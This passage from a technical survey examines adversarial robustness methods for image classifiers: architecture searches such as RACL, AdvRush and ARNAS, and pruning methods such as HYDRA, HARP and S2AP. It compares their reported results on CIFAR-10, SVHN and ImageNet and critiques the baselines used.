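where k runs over the cells, j over the nodes in a cell and i over the nodes that feed j. C covers the loss and the final classifier. Dong and colleagues draw α and β from log-normal distributions and require the bound to stay below a target with a probability of 0.9. They chose log-normal distributions because products of such variables are also log-normal and sums approximately so, which makes the probability easy to compute.

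A cell with no connections would be best by the bound alone, so the search relies on the classification loss to keep useful operations. The singular values also come from the supernet's weights, which retraining replaces, so RACL gives no guarantee about the final network's Lipschitz constant.

AdvRush, from Mok, Na and colleagues (2021), in *AdvRush*, looks for networks whose loss curves gently around each clean image. For a small change δ, the loss is approximately

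$$L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + g^{\top}\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H \delta$$

where g is the gradient with respect to the pixels and H is the matrix of second derivatives. If H has a large eigenvalue, some small change can raise the loss quickly. Computing H is expensive, so the search compares the gradients at two nearby points and penalises the difference:

$$\big\| \nabla_x L(x + h z^{*}) - \nabla_x L(x) \big\|$$

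The direction z\* is the sign of the gradient, scaled to length 1, and h is 1.5. Mok and colleagues add this penalty only in the last 10 of 60 epochs, once the supernet has learned something about the images. The search needs no adversarial training, so it takes much less computation than Guo and colleagues' method.

The theorem behind AdvRush links curvature to adversarial loss for different weights of the same architecture, assuming their clean losses are equal. It doesn't cover using curvature to rank different architectures, so the evidence for doing that is experimental.

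| Network | Score that guides the search | Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 (%) | Baselines in the same paper (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RobNet-free | Accuracy under PGD, after filtering | 52.57 (PGD-100) | DenseNet-121: 47.46; WRN-28-10: 46.90 |
| RACL | Bound on the Lipschitz constant | 49.34 (PGD-20) | PC-DARTS: 41.92; RobNet-medium: 49.13 |
| AdvRush | Curvature of the loss around clean images | 50.04 (AutoAttack) | RobNet-free: 47.00 |

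Some of these baselines are weak. RACL beats PC-DARTS, an ordinary search method, by 7.4 points but RobNet-medium by only 0.2. Dong and colleagues say they compared RACL with RobNets of similar size, but they left out RobNet-free, which is smaller than RobNet-medium and had reached 52.74 percent accuracy under PGD-20.

The WRN-28-10 in Guo and colleagues' comparison also looks poorly trained. It scored 47.10 percent under PGD-20, whereas Shihua Huang and colleagues measured 52.44 percent for the same design with the same type of loss. The higher figure almost matches RobNet-free's. RobNet-free has less than a sixth of WRN-28-10's parameters, so the evidence that it saves parameters is stronger than the evidence that it is more robust.

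### Retraining at equal computation

Shihua Huang and colleagues used TRADES to retrain three networks found by automated search, after enlarging the RACL and AdvRush networks to about 5 billion operations per image. They were comparing these networks with their own hand-designed RobustResNet-A1, so they had an interest in the outcome. They averaged the results over three runs.

| Network | Parameters (millions) | CIFAR-10, clean (%) | CIFAR-10, PGD-20 (%) | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack (%) | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack (%) |
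|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10 | 36.5 | 84.62 | 55.90 | 51.66 | 25.26 |
| RobNet-large-v2 | 33.3 | 84.57 | 52.79 | 47.48 | 23.69 |
| RACL | 32.5 | 83.91 | 55.98 | 51.37 | 25.65 |
| AdvRush | 32.6 | 84.95 | 56.99 | 52.90 | 25.27 |

RobNet-large-v2 is an enlarged RobNet that uses the same cell throughout. In Guo and colleagues' tests, it beat WRN-28-10 by 3.4 points under PGD-20. Here it trails WRN-28-10 by 3.1 points under PGD-20 and by 4.2 under AutoAttack. Because the reversal also appears under PGD-20, AutoAttack's greater strength can't explain it. The probable cause is the change in training, which helped WRN-28-10 much more.

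Of the searched networks, only AdvRush beats the wide residual network on CIFAR-10, by 1.2 points, and the two are equal on CIFAR-100. That lead is uncertain because the TRADES coefficient of 6 may lower a wide network's score by about a point. Enlarging the searched networks could equally have hurt them. Mok and colleagues chose AdvRush's cell for a network of about 4 million parameters, and it may not suit a network eight times that size. RobustResNet-A1 beat AdvRush by 1.5 points on CIFAR-10.

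### Searches for robustness against searches for clean accuracy

*Towards Accurate and Robust Architectures via Neural Architecture Search* (Ou, Feng and Sun, 2024) compares searched networks near their original sizes, testing each on CIFAR-10 after adversarial training with seven PGD steps. DARTS and P-DARTS come from searches for clean accuracy alone. The other networks, including the paper's own ARNAS, come from searches for robustness.

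| Network | Parameters (millions) | Operations per image (millions) | Clean (%) | PGD-20 (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DARTS | 3.3 | 547 | 85.17 | 50.45 | 46.79 |
| P-DARTS | 3.4 | 551 | 85.37 | 51.32 | 48.52 |
| DSRNA | 2.0 | 336 | 80.93 | 49.11 | 44.87 |
| RobNet-free | 5.6 | 800 | 85.00 | 52.09 | 48.56 |
| RACL | 3.6 | 569 | 83.97 | 52.13 | 48.59 |
| AdvRush | 4.2 | 669 | 85.59 | 52.76 | 49.28 |
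| NADAR | 4.4 | 700 | 86.23 | 53.43 | 50.44 |
| ABanditNAS-10 | 5.2 | 794 | 90.64 | 50.51 | 16.03 |
| ARNAS | 4.5 | 1,270 | 85.92 | 55.87 | 52.66 |

P-DARTS is the most informative baseline here. Its search ignored robustness, yet its accuracy under AutoAttack is within 0.1 points of RobNet-free and RACL and within 0.8 points of AdvRush. AdvRush leads RobNet-free by 0.7 points, compared with the 3.0 that Mok and colleagues reported. NADAR, which searches for an extension to a network that already has good clean accuracy, scores 1.9 points higher than P-DARTS.

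Testing with a weak attack can greatly overstate a network's robustness, as the results for ABanditNAS-10 show. It classified 81.31 percent of images correctly under FGSM, about 19 points more than any other network in the comparison. Its accuracy fell to 50.51 percent under PGD-20, 45.73 percent with 100 PGD steps and 16.03 percent under AutoAttack.

### How much of ARNAS's gain comes from the search

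ARNAS differs from the earlier searches in two ways. It allows one kind of cell in the first two-thirds of the network and another in the last third, whereas the usual space repeats one cell throughout, apart from the cells that reduce resolution. It also weighs clean and adversarial loss afresh at every step instead of adding them with fixed weights. With θ as the gradient of the clean loss with respect to the architecture scores and θ′ as that of the adversarial loss, it chooses

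$$\gamma^{*} = \underset{0 \le \gamma \le 1}{\arg\min}\; \big\| \gamma\,\theta + (1-\gamma)\,\theta' \big\|^2$$

and moves against the weighted sum. Suppose θ is (1, 0) and θ′ is (0, 2). The best γ is 0.8, and the weighted sum is (0.8, 0.4). A small step against it lowers both losses at the same rate, although the adversarial gradient is twice as long. With equal weights, the sum would be (0.5, 1), and the adversarial loss would fall four times as fast as the clean loss.

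Much of the gain, however, seems to come from a width rule that Ou and colleagues set by hand. Searched networks usually double their channels at each of the two reductions in resolution, so their widths are in the ratio 1:2:4. ARNAS uses 1:2:2, which narrows the last third of the network relative to the rest. With the usual ratio, allowing two kinds of cell raised accuracy under PGD-20 from 51.82 to 52.36 percent. Changing the ratio to 1:2:2 then raised it to 55.87 percent. Ou and colleagues did not test the new widths with only one kind of cell, which would have isolated the benefit of having two.

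The narrower last stage agrees with the findings on wide residual networks and requires a similar amount of computation. ARNAS has about as many parameters as AdvRush but needs nearly twice as many operations. Ou and colleagues infer that the extra computation contributes to ARNAS's robustness.

In 40 searched networks, the ten best from each of four runs, the early cells mostly used separable convolutions. The late cells had no skip connections and tended to use dilated convolutions, whose filters leave gaps between the input positions they cover.

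The results on harder images are mixed. *On Adversarial Robustness* reported that, without adversarial training, searched networks are less robust than hand-designed ones under strong attacks, and that the gap widens on larger datasets. Ou and colleagues argue that ARNAS is an exception, citing its 50.00 percent accuracy under FGSM on Tiny-ImageNet, compared with 27.82 percent for the hand-designed WRN-34-12. Under PGD-20, a stronger attack, WRN-34-12 is more robust, with 24.83 percent accuracy compared with 21.49 percent for ARNAS.

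### A whole search space under adversarial training

An individual search leaves most of the networks in its search space untrained, so it can't show how good the best one is. Yongtao Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained every distinct network in one space for *Robust NAS Under Adversarial Training* and published the results as NAS-RobBench-201. Each network in the space is built from a cell with six edges, and each edge has one of five operations: a 3-by-3 convolution, a 1-by-1 convolution, average pooling, a skip connection or zero. Of the 15,625 possible combinations, 6,466 are distinct.

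Every distinct network in the benchmark was trained three times on each of three datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a version of ImageNet with 120 classes and 16-by-16-pixel images. Each run lasted 50 epochs and used seven-step PGD with a budget of 8/255. The roughly 58,000 runs took about 107,000 GPU hours. The benchmark records accuracy on clean images, under FGSM and PGD-20 at 3/255 and 8/255, and under AutoAttack at 8/255. Anyone can now test a search method by looking up the results.

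Accuracy under FGSM on CIFAR-10 ranges from about 40 to 70 percent across the search space. Yongtao Wu and colleagues take this spread as evidence that design matters greatly, but the space includes cells with hardly any convolutions, and the comparison does not hold size or computation fixed. The ten most robust cells use 3-by-3 convolutions, the operation with the most weights, on most edges, but a skip connection works best on the fourth edge. In the usual numbering for this space, that edge joins the cell's input directly to its output, so the best cells closely resemble residual blocks.

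Clean and robust accuracy rank architectures almost identically. Their Spearman correlation, which equals 1 when two rankings agree completely, is 0.985 under PGD at 8/255. Even clean accuracy after ordinary training correlates at 0.970 with PGD accuracy after adversarial training. The rankings agree less well among the top architectures, which are the ones a search has to choose between.

Searches on the benchmark show how much this disagreement affects robustness. Yongtao Wu and colleagues ran each search method 100 times, with 150 lookups per run. The next table compares the average PGD-20 accuracy at 8/255 of networks chosen by clean accuracy and networks chosen by PGD accuracy.

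| Search method | Chosen by clean accuracy (%) | Chosen by PGD accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random search | 47.0 | 47.1 |
| Regularised evolution | 47.6 | 47.8 |
| Local search | 47.8 | 48.1 |

The network with the best average robust accuracy scores 48.2 percent. Searching for robust accuracy instead of clean accuracy therefore gains at most 0.3 points in this search space, and random search comes within 1.2 points of the best network. This is consistent with the small difference between P-DARTS and most of the robust searches. But the search space is small and doesn't vary depth or width, and changes to those produced larger gains in residual networks.

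Networks also rank similarly by robustness on all three datasets. A search on a small dataset may therefore be useful for a larger one, although none of the three has images larger than 32 by 32 pixels.

### What the generalisation theorem establishes

Yongtao Wu and colleagues also prove a bound on the error of a searched network on new images. It relies on the neural tangent kernel, which measures how much a small training step on one image would change the network's output for another. For two images, the kernel is the inner product of the gradients of their outputs with respect to the initial weights, in the limit of infinite width. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the expected error under attack is at most

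$$\sqrt{\frac{L^2\, y^{\top} \tilde{K}^{-1} y}{N}} + \sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{N}}$$

with probability at least 1 − δ. L is the number of layers, N the number of training examples and y the list of their labels, each +1 or −1. The matrix K̃ holds the kernel values for all pairs of training images. When training uses only attacked images, K̃ compares images attacked twice, with the second attack starting where the first ended. The matching bound for clean accuracy then uses images attacked once.

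The theorem identifies a quantity through which the choice of activations, skip connections and filter sizes can affect robustness. It doesn't show that a network with a smaller bound is more robust than another, because either network's bound may be far above its true error. A simpler version of the bound replaces the label term with its upper limit, N divided by the smallest eigenvalue of K̃. N then cancels in the first term, leaving L divided by the square root of that eigenvalue, so more data no longer directly reduces that term.

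Like Zhu and colleagues' main results, the proof assumes "lazy" training, in this case of extremely wide networks. It covers two-class problems and leaves out pooling, one of the benchmark's five operations.

A kernel score could still help screen candidates before any training, using little compute. On the benchmark, scores from attacked images correlated more strongly with accuracy after adversarial training than scores from clean images did. To save time, Yongtao Wu and colleagues estimated the smallest eigenvalue from the Frobenius norm, which measures the overall size of a matrix's entries. A matrix can have large entries and a tiny smallest eigenvalue, so these correlations support the score as a practical guide but don't test the theorem.

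## Does HYDRA add robustness or preserve it while pruning?

Architecture search chooses a network's layout before the final training, whereas HYDRA starts from a network that adversarial training has already made robust, removes most of its connections, and retrains the rest. Sehwag, Wang and colleagues (2020) designed it for devices that need robust classifiers but have little memory. In most of their experiments, the pruned network is less robust than the dense one it came from, though it loses less robustness than it would with other pruning methods. In a few experiments, the pruned network is more robust.

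### How HYDRA chooses which weights to keep

Pruning a connection means setting its weight to zero for good. The usual rule, magnitude pruning, removes the weights closest to zero, on the assumption that they matter least. Sehwag and colleagues argue that this assumption comes from ordinary training and serves robust networks badly. HYDRA instead looks for the set of weights that gives the lowest adversarial loss:

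$$\hat{m} = \underset{m \in \{0,1\}^N}{\arg\min}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[L_{\mathrm{adv}}(\theta \odot m,\, x,\, y)\big] \quad \text{with at most } k \text{ ones in } m$$

Here θ holds the N weights of the trained network. The mask m has a 1 for each weight kept and a 0 for each weight pruned, and ⊙ multiplies θ and m entry by entry. There are too many masks to try them all, so HYDRA gives each weight an importance score and trains the scores.

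On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, the procedure begins with 100 epochs of adversarial training on the dense network. HYDRA then freezes the weights and sets the starting scores of layer i to

$$s_i^{(0)} = \sqrt{\frac{6}{\text{fan-in}_i}} \times \frac{\theta_i}{\max|\theta_i|}$$

where the fan-in is the number of inputs that each unit of the layer receives. For the next 20 epochs only the scores change. At each step, HYDRA keeps the weights whose scores have the largest absolute values, attacks the training images with PGD against this pruned network, and computes the loss. Every layer loses the same share of its weights, because the algorithm might otherwise empty the large fully connected layers.

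Because of the cutoff, a small change to a score usually leaves the mask unchanged, so the true gradient is zero and gradient descent can't update the scores. HYDRA therefore uses a straight-through estimator, which treats each mask entry as if it were the score when passing the gradient back. The scores of weights outside the current mask also receive gradients, so those weights can return. After the 20 epochs, HYDRA fixes the mask and fine-tunes the surviving weights adversarially for another 100 epochs, starting from their pretrained values.

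Within a layer, the starting scores rank the weights by magnitude, so training begins from the mask that magnitude pruning would choose and improves on it. The square-root factor does not affect that ranking, but it determines how far a score must move to change rank. In a late layer of VGG-16, with 512 input channels and 3-by-3 filters, the fan-in is 4,608 and the scores start between −0.036 and 0.036. Without the factor, they would start between −1 and 1, and gradients of the same size would need about 28 times as many steps to reorder them. At a pruning ratio of 99 percent, removing the factor lowered robust accuracy before fine-tuning from 35.8 to 31.6 percent.

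### A layer with four weights

An invented example shows how the learned mask can differ from magnitude pruning. Four weights feed one unit, whose output should be high for the image's correct class. The pruning ratio is 50 percent, so two weights remain. The attacker can lower each input by 0.2 and lowers all four because other units use the same inputs.

| Weight | Input | Contribution, clean | Contribution, attacked | Starting score | Trained score |
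|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 1.22 | 1.70 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.77 | 4.37 |
| 0.4 | 0.45 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.61 | 1.81 |
| 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.63 |

A contribution is the weight times its input. With the straight-through estimator, each score moves in proportion to its weight's contribution under attack. For the trained scores in the table, we assume that the updates add up to 12 times that contribution.

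Magnitude pruning keeps the weights 0.8 and 0.5. HYDRA keeps 0.5 and 0.4, because the 0.8 weight multiplies a weak input that the attack almost wipes out. With HYDRA's choice, the unit's output under attack is 0.40 instead of 0.34, and its clean output is 0.58 instead of 0.60. Training the scores on clean images would have kept the 0.8 weight, because it contributes more to the clean output than the 0.4 weight does.

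Sehwag and colleagues found a similar pattern in the real masks for VGG-16, where HYDRA removed some large weights and kept some smaller ones, though it still discarded weights very close to zero.

### The pruned network against the dense one

The main experiments use WRN-28-4, which has 6.1 million weights. On CIFAR-10, Sehwag and colleagues trained it with 500,000 extra images. They measured robust accuracy with 50 PGD steps and ten restarts at a perturbation budget of 8/255.

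| WRN-28-4 | CIFAR-10, magnitude pruning (%) | CIFAR-10, HYDRA (%) | SVHN, magnitude pruning (%) | SVHN, HYDRA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense network | 57.2 | 57.2 | 60.1 | 60.1 |
| 90% pruned | 53.8 | 55.2 | 59.4 | 62.8 |
| 95% pruned | 48.8 | 54.2 | 53.4 | 59.8 |
| 99% pruned | 36.1 | 47.3 | 45.3 | 52.4 |

On CIFAR-10, HYDRA loses 2.0, 3.0 and 9.9 points against the dense network. Clean accuracy drops by similar amounts, from 85.6 to 83.7, 82.7 and 75.6 percent. Losing only 3 points after removing 19 of every 20 weights is a good result, but it is a loss. Larger networks have more to spare. WRN-28-10 lost only 0.3 points at 90 percent. (Sehwag and colleagues contrast this with a loss of 1.4 points for WRN-28-4, but their own results give 2.0.)

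The exception is SVHN, where the network pruned to 90 percent is 2.7 points more robust than the dense one. Its clean accuracy also rises, from 93.5 to 94.4 percent. The additional fine-tuning can't be the whole reason, because magnitude pruning gets the same fine-tuning and ends up below the dense network. Sehwag and colleagues take the gain as a sign that the dense network had room to generalise better. A dense network trained for the same 220 epochs would be a useful control.

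However, the gain does not seem general. VGG-16 loses 1.1 points on SVHN at the same pruning ratio. *S2AP* (Piras, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports results for HYDRA on WRN-28-4, trained on SVHN with TRADES. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 42.35 percent for the dense network and 42.95, 36.29, 43.99 and 31.24 percent at pruning ratios of 80, 90, 95 and 99 percent. Accuracy 6 points below the dense network at 90 percent pruning and 1.6 points above it at 95 percent suggests unstable training more than a benefit from sparsity.

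VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 also shows an apparent gain. With Mądry and colleagues' form of adversarial training and no extra images, robust accuracy rose from 44.2 percent in the dense network to 45.1 percent at a pruning ratio of 90 percent and 44.7 percent at 95 percent. Clean accuracy fell by 2.8 and 5.4 points respectively. An older pruning method also slightly outperformed the dense network, at 44.4 percent, so the gain does not depend on HYDRA's importance scores. Robust overfitting in the dense network could explain it, since a pruned network has less capacity to memorise attacked training images.

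On ImageNet the losses are much larger. A dense ResNet-50 classified 32.0 percent of images correctly under PGD at 4/255. That accuracy fell to 21.4 percent when HYDRA pruned 95 percent of the weights, and to 13.0 percent when it pruned 99 percent. ResNet-50 has about four times as many weights as WRN-28-4 but must distinguish a hundred times as many classes, so fewer of its weights are likely to be redundant.

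### Magnitude pruning and training from scratch

The case for HYDRA is stronger when it is compared with other ways of getting a sparse network. On CIFAR-10 with WRN-28-4, it beats magnitude pruning by 1.4, 5.4 and 11.2 points as the pruning ratio rises. The gains on ImageNet are smaller, at 1.8 points with 95 percent pruning and 3.2 points with 99 percent. Running magnitude pruning in 20 rounds instead of one didn't close that gap.

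HYDRA also beats magnitude pruning when both use ordinary training, with clean accuracy 4.3 points higher on VGG-16 at 99 percent pruning. The corresponding gain in robust accuracy is 7.6 points. Learning the mask is therefore a better way to prune in general, and it helps more when the network has to be robust.

The table compares ways of producing a sparse VGG-16 on CIFAR-10. Training a sparse network from random weights does worst at extreme pruning ratios. The dense network is 51.9 percent accurate under the same attack.

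| Sparse VGG-16 | 90% pruned (%) | 95% pruned (%) | 99% pruned (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained from scratch | 45.6 | 42.3 | 24.6 |
| Magnitude pruning | 47.7 | 45.2 | 34.1 |
| Learned scores, random start (four kinds) | 44.8–45.2 | 42.1–42.5 | 36.4–36.8 |
| HYDRA | 49.5 | 48.7 | 41.7 |

At 99 percent pruning, HYDRA is 17.1 points more robust than the network trained from scratch. HYDRA starts with weights from a dense network that had the capacity to learn the task, while the network trained from scratch has to learn it with about 153,000 weights. This fits the evidence from Mądry and colleagues that small networks struggle to learn from attacked images.

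At 99 percent pruning, HYDRA beats both training from scratch and magnitude pruning even when its scores start from random values, so learning the scores helps by itself at extreme ratios. Starting from the weights' magnitudes adds about another 5 points. Sehwag and colleagues describe random starts as worse than training from scratch, but that is clearly true only at 90 percent.

These results don't show that a sparse network beats a small dense one. The network trained from scratch keeps VGG-16's layout but is missing 99 percent of the connections, and a designer who wanted 153,000 weights would probably use fewer channels instead. For example, narrowing the last stage of a wide residual network removes most of its weights without pruning. A small dense network with the same number of weights and the same training would be a harder baseline to beat.

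Sehwag and colleagues also compared HYDRA with a method based on ADMM, the alternating direction method of multipliers. The ADMM method alternates between training the weights and pulling them towards a sparse version of the network, then removes the smallest weights. It needs 100 epochs for pruning, while HYDRA needs 20. At 99 percent pruning, HYDRA led by 5.5 points on ResNet-18 and by 16.4 on MobileNet-v2, a network already designed to be compact. The lead on MobileNet-v2 is mostly due to the ADMM method failing there, as it scored 10.0 percent, the same as guessing among ten classes.

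### Robust subnetworks inside networks that are not robust

HYDRA normally trains the weights and the mask for the same goal. In another experiment, Sehwag and colleagues used different goals for the two and skipped fine-tuning, so the weights never changed after pretraining. They removed half the weights of VGG-16 and chose the mask by clean, adversarial or certified training. Each column in the table gives the score of a different mask on the measure it was trained for.

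| Pretraining of the weights | Mask for clean images: clean accuracy (%) | Mask for attacked images: PGD-50 (%) | Mask for randomised smoothing: certified accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.0 | 43.5 | 53.0 |
| Adversarial | 94.1 | 51.4 | 63.6 |
| Randomised smoothing | 93.7 | 48.8 | 60.7 |

The ordinary network had 0 percent robust accuracy under this attack. A subnetwork with half of its weights, their values unchanged, reaches 43.5 percent, which is 8.4 points below a dense network after full adversarial training.

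The mask is itself a product of adversarial training. VGG-16 has 15.3 million weights, so there are nearly 2 to the power of 15.3 million ways to keep half of them, and the search picks one by minimising the loss on PGD images. Setting a weight to zero changes the network as a gradient step on that weight does, but more crudely. The experiment shows that adversarial optimisation can succeed even when it can only choose which weights to set to zero. It doesn't show that the robustness was already in the network, that ordinary training produces it, or that an arbitrary sparse mask would provide it.

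The clean column supports this reading. The dense, adversarially trained network classifies 82.7 percent of clean images correctly, but a mask trained on clean images raises this to 94.1 percent. Masks can evidently shift a network towards whichever objective they are trained on.

Robust scratch tickets, another pruning method, goes further and trains a mask on weights that have never been trained. In Piras and colleagues' S2AP experiments, 5 percent of the weights of a randomly initialised ResNet-18 reached 34.9 percent under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. The results are fragile, though. VGG-16 stayed between 11 and 15 percent, not far above guessing. In an earlier benchmark by a team that included several of the same researchers, the method reached only 16.8 percent on ResNet-18 with the same share of weights, and the team said they could not reproduce the published results.

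### HYDRA with certified training

HYDRA needs only a loss to minimise, so it can also prune networks trained for certified accuracy. Sehwag and colleagues tried three such methods:

- Randomised smoothing classifies many copies of an image with random noise added and takes the majority vote, which gives a statistical guarantee.
- CROWN-IBP passes the range of possible values through the network layer by layer and trains on the worst case that this range allows.
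- MixTrain combines the ordinary loss with a similar bound, which it computes for a few images at a time.

All the certificates cover changes of up to 2/255, a quarter of the limit in the attack experiments. For randomised smoothing, the guarantee covers an L2 radius of 110/255, which is almost exactly how far an image moves when all 3,072 of its values change by 2/255. The last two methods work only with small networks, so for these Sehwag and colleagues used a convolutional network with 2.5 million weights.

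| Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 (%) | Dense | 90% pruned, magnitude / HYDRA | 95% pruned, magnitude / HYDRA | 99% pruned, magnitude / HYDRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised smoothing, WRN-28-4 | 63.3 | 61.0 / 63.0 | 59.9 / 62.5 | 49.1 / 56.0 |
| CROWN-IBP, small network | 45.5 | 46.9 / 47.0 | 46.1 / 46.2 | 34.6 / 39.4 |
| MixTrain, small network | 47.7 | 47.1 / 49.6 | 39.3 / 45.3 | 25.8 / 35.3 |

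With randomised smoothing, HYDRA preserves nearly all the certified accuracy up to a pruning ratio of 95 percent. With the other two methods, networks at a 90 percent pruning ratio have higher certified accuracy than the dense network. For CROWN-IBP, magnitude pruning gains just as much as HYDRA, so the choice of which weights to prune hardly matters.

Certified accuracy is a lower bound on robust accuracy, so it can rise because a network has become easier to verify, even if the network doesn't resist more attacks. The ranges in CROWN-IBP widen at each layer in proportion to the absolute sizes of the weights, so removing weights can narrow them. The gain is also small and uncertain. In a separate series of results for the same network, certified accuracy at a pruning ratio of 90 percent is 46.1 percent instead of 47.0, and it is almost the same at every ratio from 10 percent upwards.

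The largest improvement in the study, 34.1 points, was with MixTrain on SVHN at 95 percent pruning. The magnitude-pruned network scored 19.6 percent on both clean and certified accuracy, which is what a network scores if it gives every image the same label. HYDRA avoided this at 95 percent pruning but not at 99 percent.

### HARP, FlyingBird and the layer ratios

Later methods differ from HYDRA mainly in that they don't prune every layer by the same ratio. The first layer of VGG-16 has 1,728 weights. Pruning 99 percent of them leaves 17 weights for 64 channels, so at least 47 channels receive no input from the image. A late layer with 2.4 million weights keeps about 23,600 at the same ratio. Pruning about 1,700 more weights from that layer would make it possible to keep the whole first layer without increasing the total number of weights.

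HARP, which Qi Zhao and Christian Wressnegger introduced in *Holistic Adversarially Robust Pruning* (2024), extends HYDRA in this direction. According to *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity* (2025), HARP learns both how many weights to remove from each layer and which ones. FlyingBird instead prunes while the network trains. It removes the smallest weights, restores removed ones whose gradients are large, and lets each layer's pruning ratio change.

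In *Adversarial Pruning* (2024), Piras, Pintor and colleagues catalogued 26 methods for pruning robust networks and retested those with usable code. They trained HYDRA without its extra images and ran AutoAttack at 8/255 on the full test set. The table gives results for HYDRA, its two strongest rivals and two forms of magnitude pruning. One form removes the same share of weights from every layer, and the other sets each layer's share using LAMP, a formula that needs no extra training.

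| CIFAR-10, AutoAttack (%) | ResNet-18: dense | 90% | 95% | 99% | VGG-16: dense | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HYDRA | 46.92 | 43.34 | 42.45 | 38.80 | 42.78 | 43.81 | 42.61 | 35.56 |
| HARP | 49.48 | 45.40 | 45.69 | 45.50 | 45.09 | 42.83 | 41.21 | 42.02 |
| FlyingBird | none | 46.49 | 46.10 | 42.02 | none | 43.95 | 44.47 | 40.49 |
| Magnitude, equal ratios | not given | 39.69 | 37.57 | 30.04 | not given | 35.54 | 32.47 | 27.52 |
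| Magnitude, LAMP ratios | not given | 42.19 | 39.94 | 36.98 | not given | 40.12 | 37.81 | 33.07 |

From the lowest pruning ratio to the highest, HYDRA ranks sixth, fifth and third on ResNet-18 and second, second and fifth on VGG-16 among the ten methods that remove individual weights. It beats HARP on VGG-16 at 90 and 95 percent pruning, although Piras and colleagues conclude that HARP and FlyingBird consistently beat the other methods.

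The dense networks also differ, with HARP's ResNet-18 2.6 points more robust than HYDRA's before pruning. Pruning 90 percent of the weights lowers robustness by 3.6 points for HYDRA and 4.1 for HARP. HARP's advantage appears at 99 percent, where pruning every layer by the same ratio leaves the small layers with almost no weights. At that level, HARP loses 4.0 points and HYDRA loses 8.1.

The comparison with magnitude pruning supports this explanation. HYDRA beats magnitude pruning with equal layer ratios by 3.7 to 10.1 points, but its lead over magnitude pruning with LAMP ratios is only 1.2 to 4.8 points. Better layer ratios can therefore provide roughly half or more of HYDRA's advantage without learned scores. FlyingBird, which also evaluates weights by their magnitude, beats HYDRA in all six cases.

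### Results from a shared starting point

In the S2AP experiments, HYDRA and HARP prune the same dense networks, so unequal starting networks do not distort the comparison. Two of the S2AP researchers had also created HARP. S2AP addresses a weakness of any method that selects weights by a score cutoff. When many scores lie close together, a tiny change can swap weights in and out of the mask. S2AP first shifts the scores slightly in the direction that raises the loss most, then computes the update there and applies it to the original scores. This favours masks that still work well when the scores change slightly. The pruning step takes roughly 15 percent longer with S2AP.

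| CIFAR-10, AutoAttack (%) | ResNet-18: 90% | 95% | 99% | WRN-28-4: 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense network | 49.36 | 49.36 | 49.36 | 50.12 | 50.12 | 50.12 |
| HYDRA | 46.76 | 42.95 | 36.10 | 50.17 | 49.22 | 42.28 |
| HYDRA with S2AP | 47.27 | 44.21 | 37.24 | 50.40 | 49.40 | 42.01 |
| HARP | 49.47 | 48.29 | 42.24 | 50.52 | 50.57 | 44.68 |
| HARP with S2AP | 50.34 | 49.50 | 42.98 | 51.83 | 51.04 | 44.93 |

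HYDRA removes 90 percent of the weights from WRN-28-4 without reducing robustness, partly through fine-tuning. With the mask alone, the network scored 47.75 percent at this pruning ratio and 34.57 percent at a ratio of 99 percent. Fine-tuning the remaining weights raised these scores by 2.4 and 7.7 points, but it brought no improvement at a ratio of 80 percent.

HARP beats HYDRA in 11 of 12 comparisons on CIFAR-10, which include VGG-16 and a pruning ratio of 80 percent. On SVHN, HYDRA wins eight of 12. Results for a single method also vary between studies. HARP started from nearly the same ResNet-18 accuracy in the benchmark and in the S2AP experiments, yet at a 90 percent ratio it scored 45.40 percent in one and 49.47 percent in the other. That difference is larger than most gaps between methods, so small differences in rank mean little.

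HARP with S2AP is the best candidate for pruning that adds robustness. With 90 percent of the weights pruned, it beats the dense WRN-28-4 by 1.7 points. But S2AP also changes the fine-tuning to train against small harmful shifts in the weights. Earlier work had shown that this technique improves robustness without any pruning, and the dense network was trained without it. The proper baseline would be a dense network trained with the same weight shifts. Before fine-tuning, the S2AP mask scored 50.79 percent and the ordinary HARP mask 50.56, a gap smaller than the standard deviations, which were above 0.7.

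On ImageNet, every pruned version still loses much of the dense network's robust accuracy. The dense ResNet-50 scored 36.82 percent, while HYDRA kept 20.13 percent and HARP 24.05 percent at a pruning ratio of 90 percent. S2AP raised these to 24.23 and 25.61 percent. Piras and colleagues also used HYDRA to prune a small vision transformer on CIFAR-10, which they believe is the first such attempt with robust pruning. Its robust accuracy fell only from 26.45 to 24.71 percent as the pruning ratio rose from 20 to 50 percent, but they give no result for the dense transformer.

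Another method, TSCNC, constrains the weights so that fewer of them are large. *Lipschitz Constant Meets Condition Number* (2025) reports that TSCNC beats HYDRA by 4.3 points on CIFAR-10 and 4.06 on CIFAR-100, averaged over two networks. The paper attributes HYDRA's deficit to pruned weight matrices that no longer have full rank, so some combinations of a layer's inputs don't affect its output. The layer loses information, but an attacker can't exploit those combinations in that layer either, so low rank alone doesn't explain lower robustness.

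### Removing channels instead of single weights

A network with 90 percent of its weights removed at scattered positions takes less storage but runs little faster on ordinary processors. Removing whole filters, and their channels with them, leaves a smaller network with a regular structure that runs faster on any hardware.

HYDRA's original results for filter pruning are poor. When it removed half the filters of VGG-16, robust accuracy fell from about 51 percent to 38.0 percent, compared with 34.7 percent for magnitude pruning. With 90 percent of the filters removed, robust accuracy was below 17 percent for both methods.

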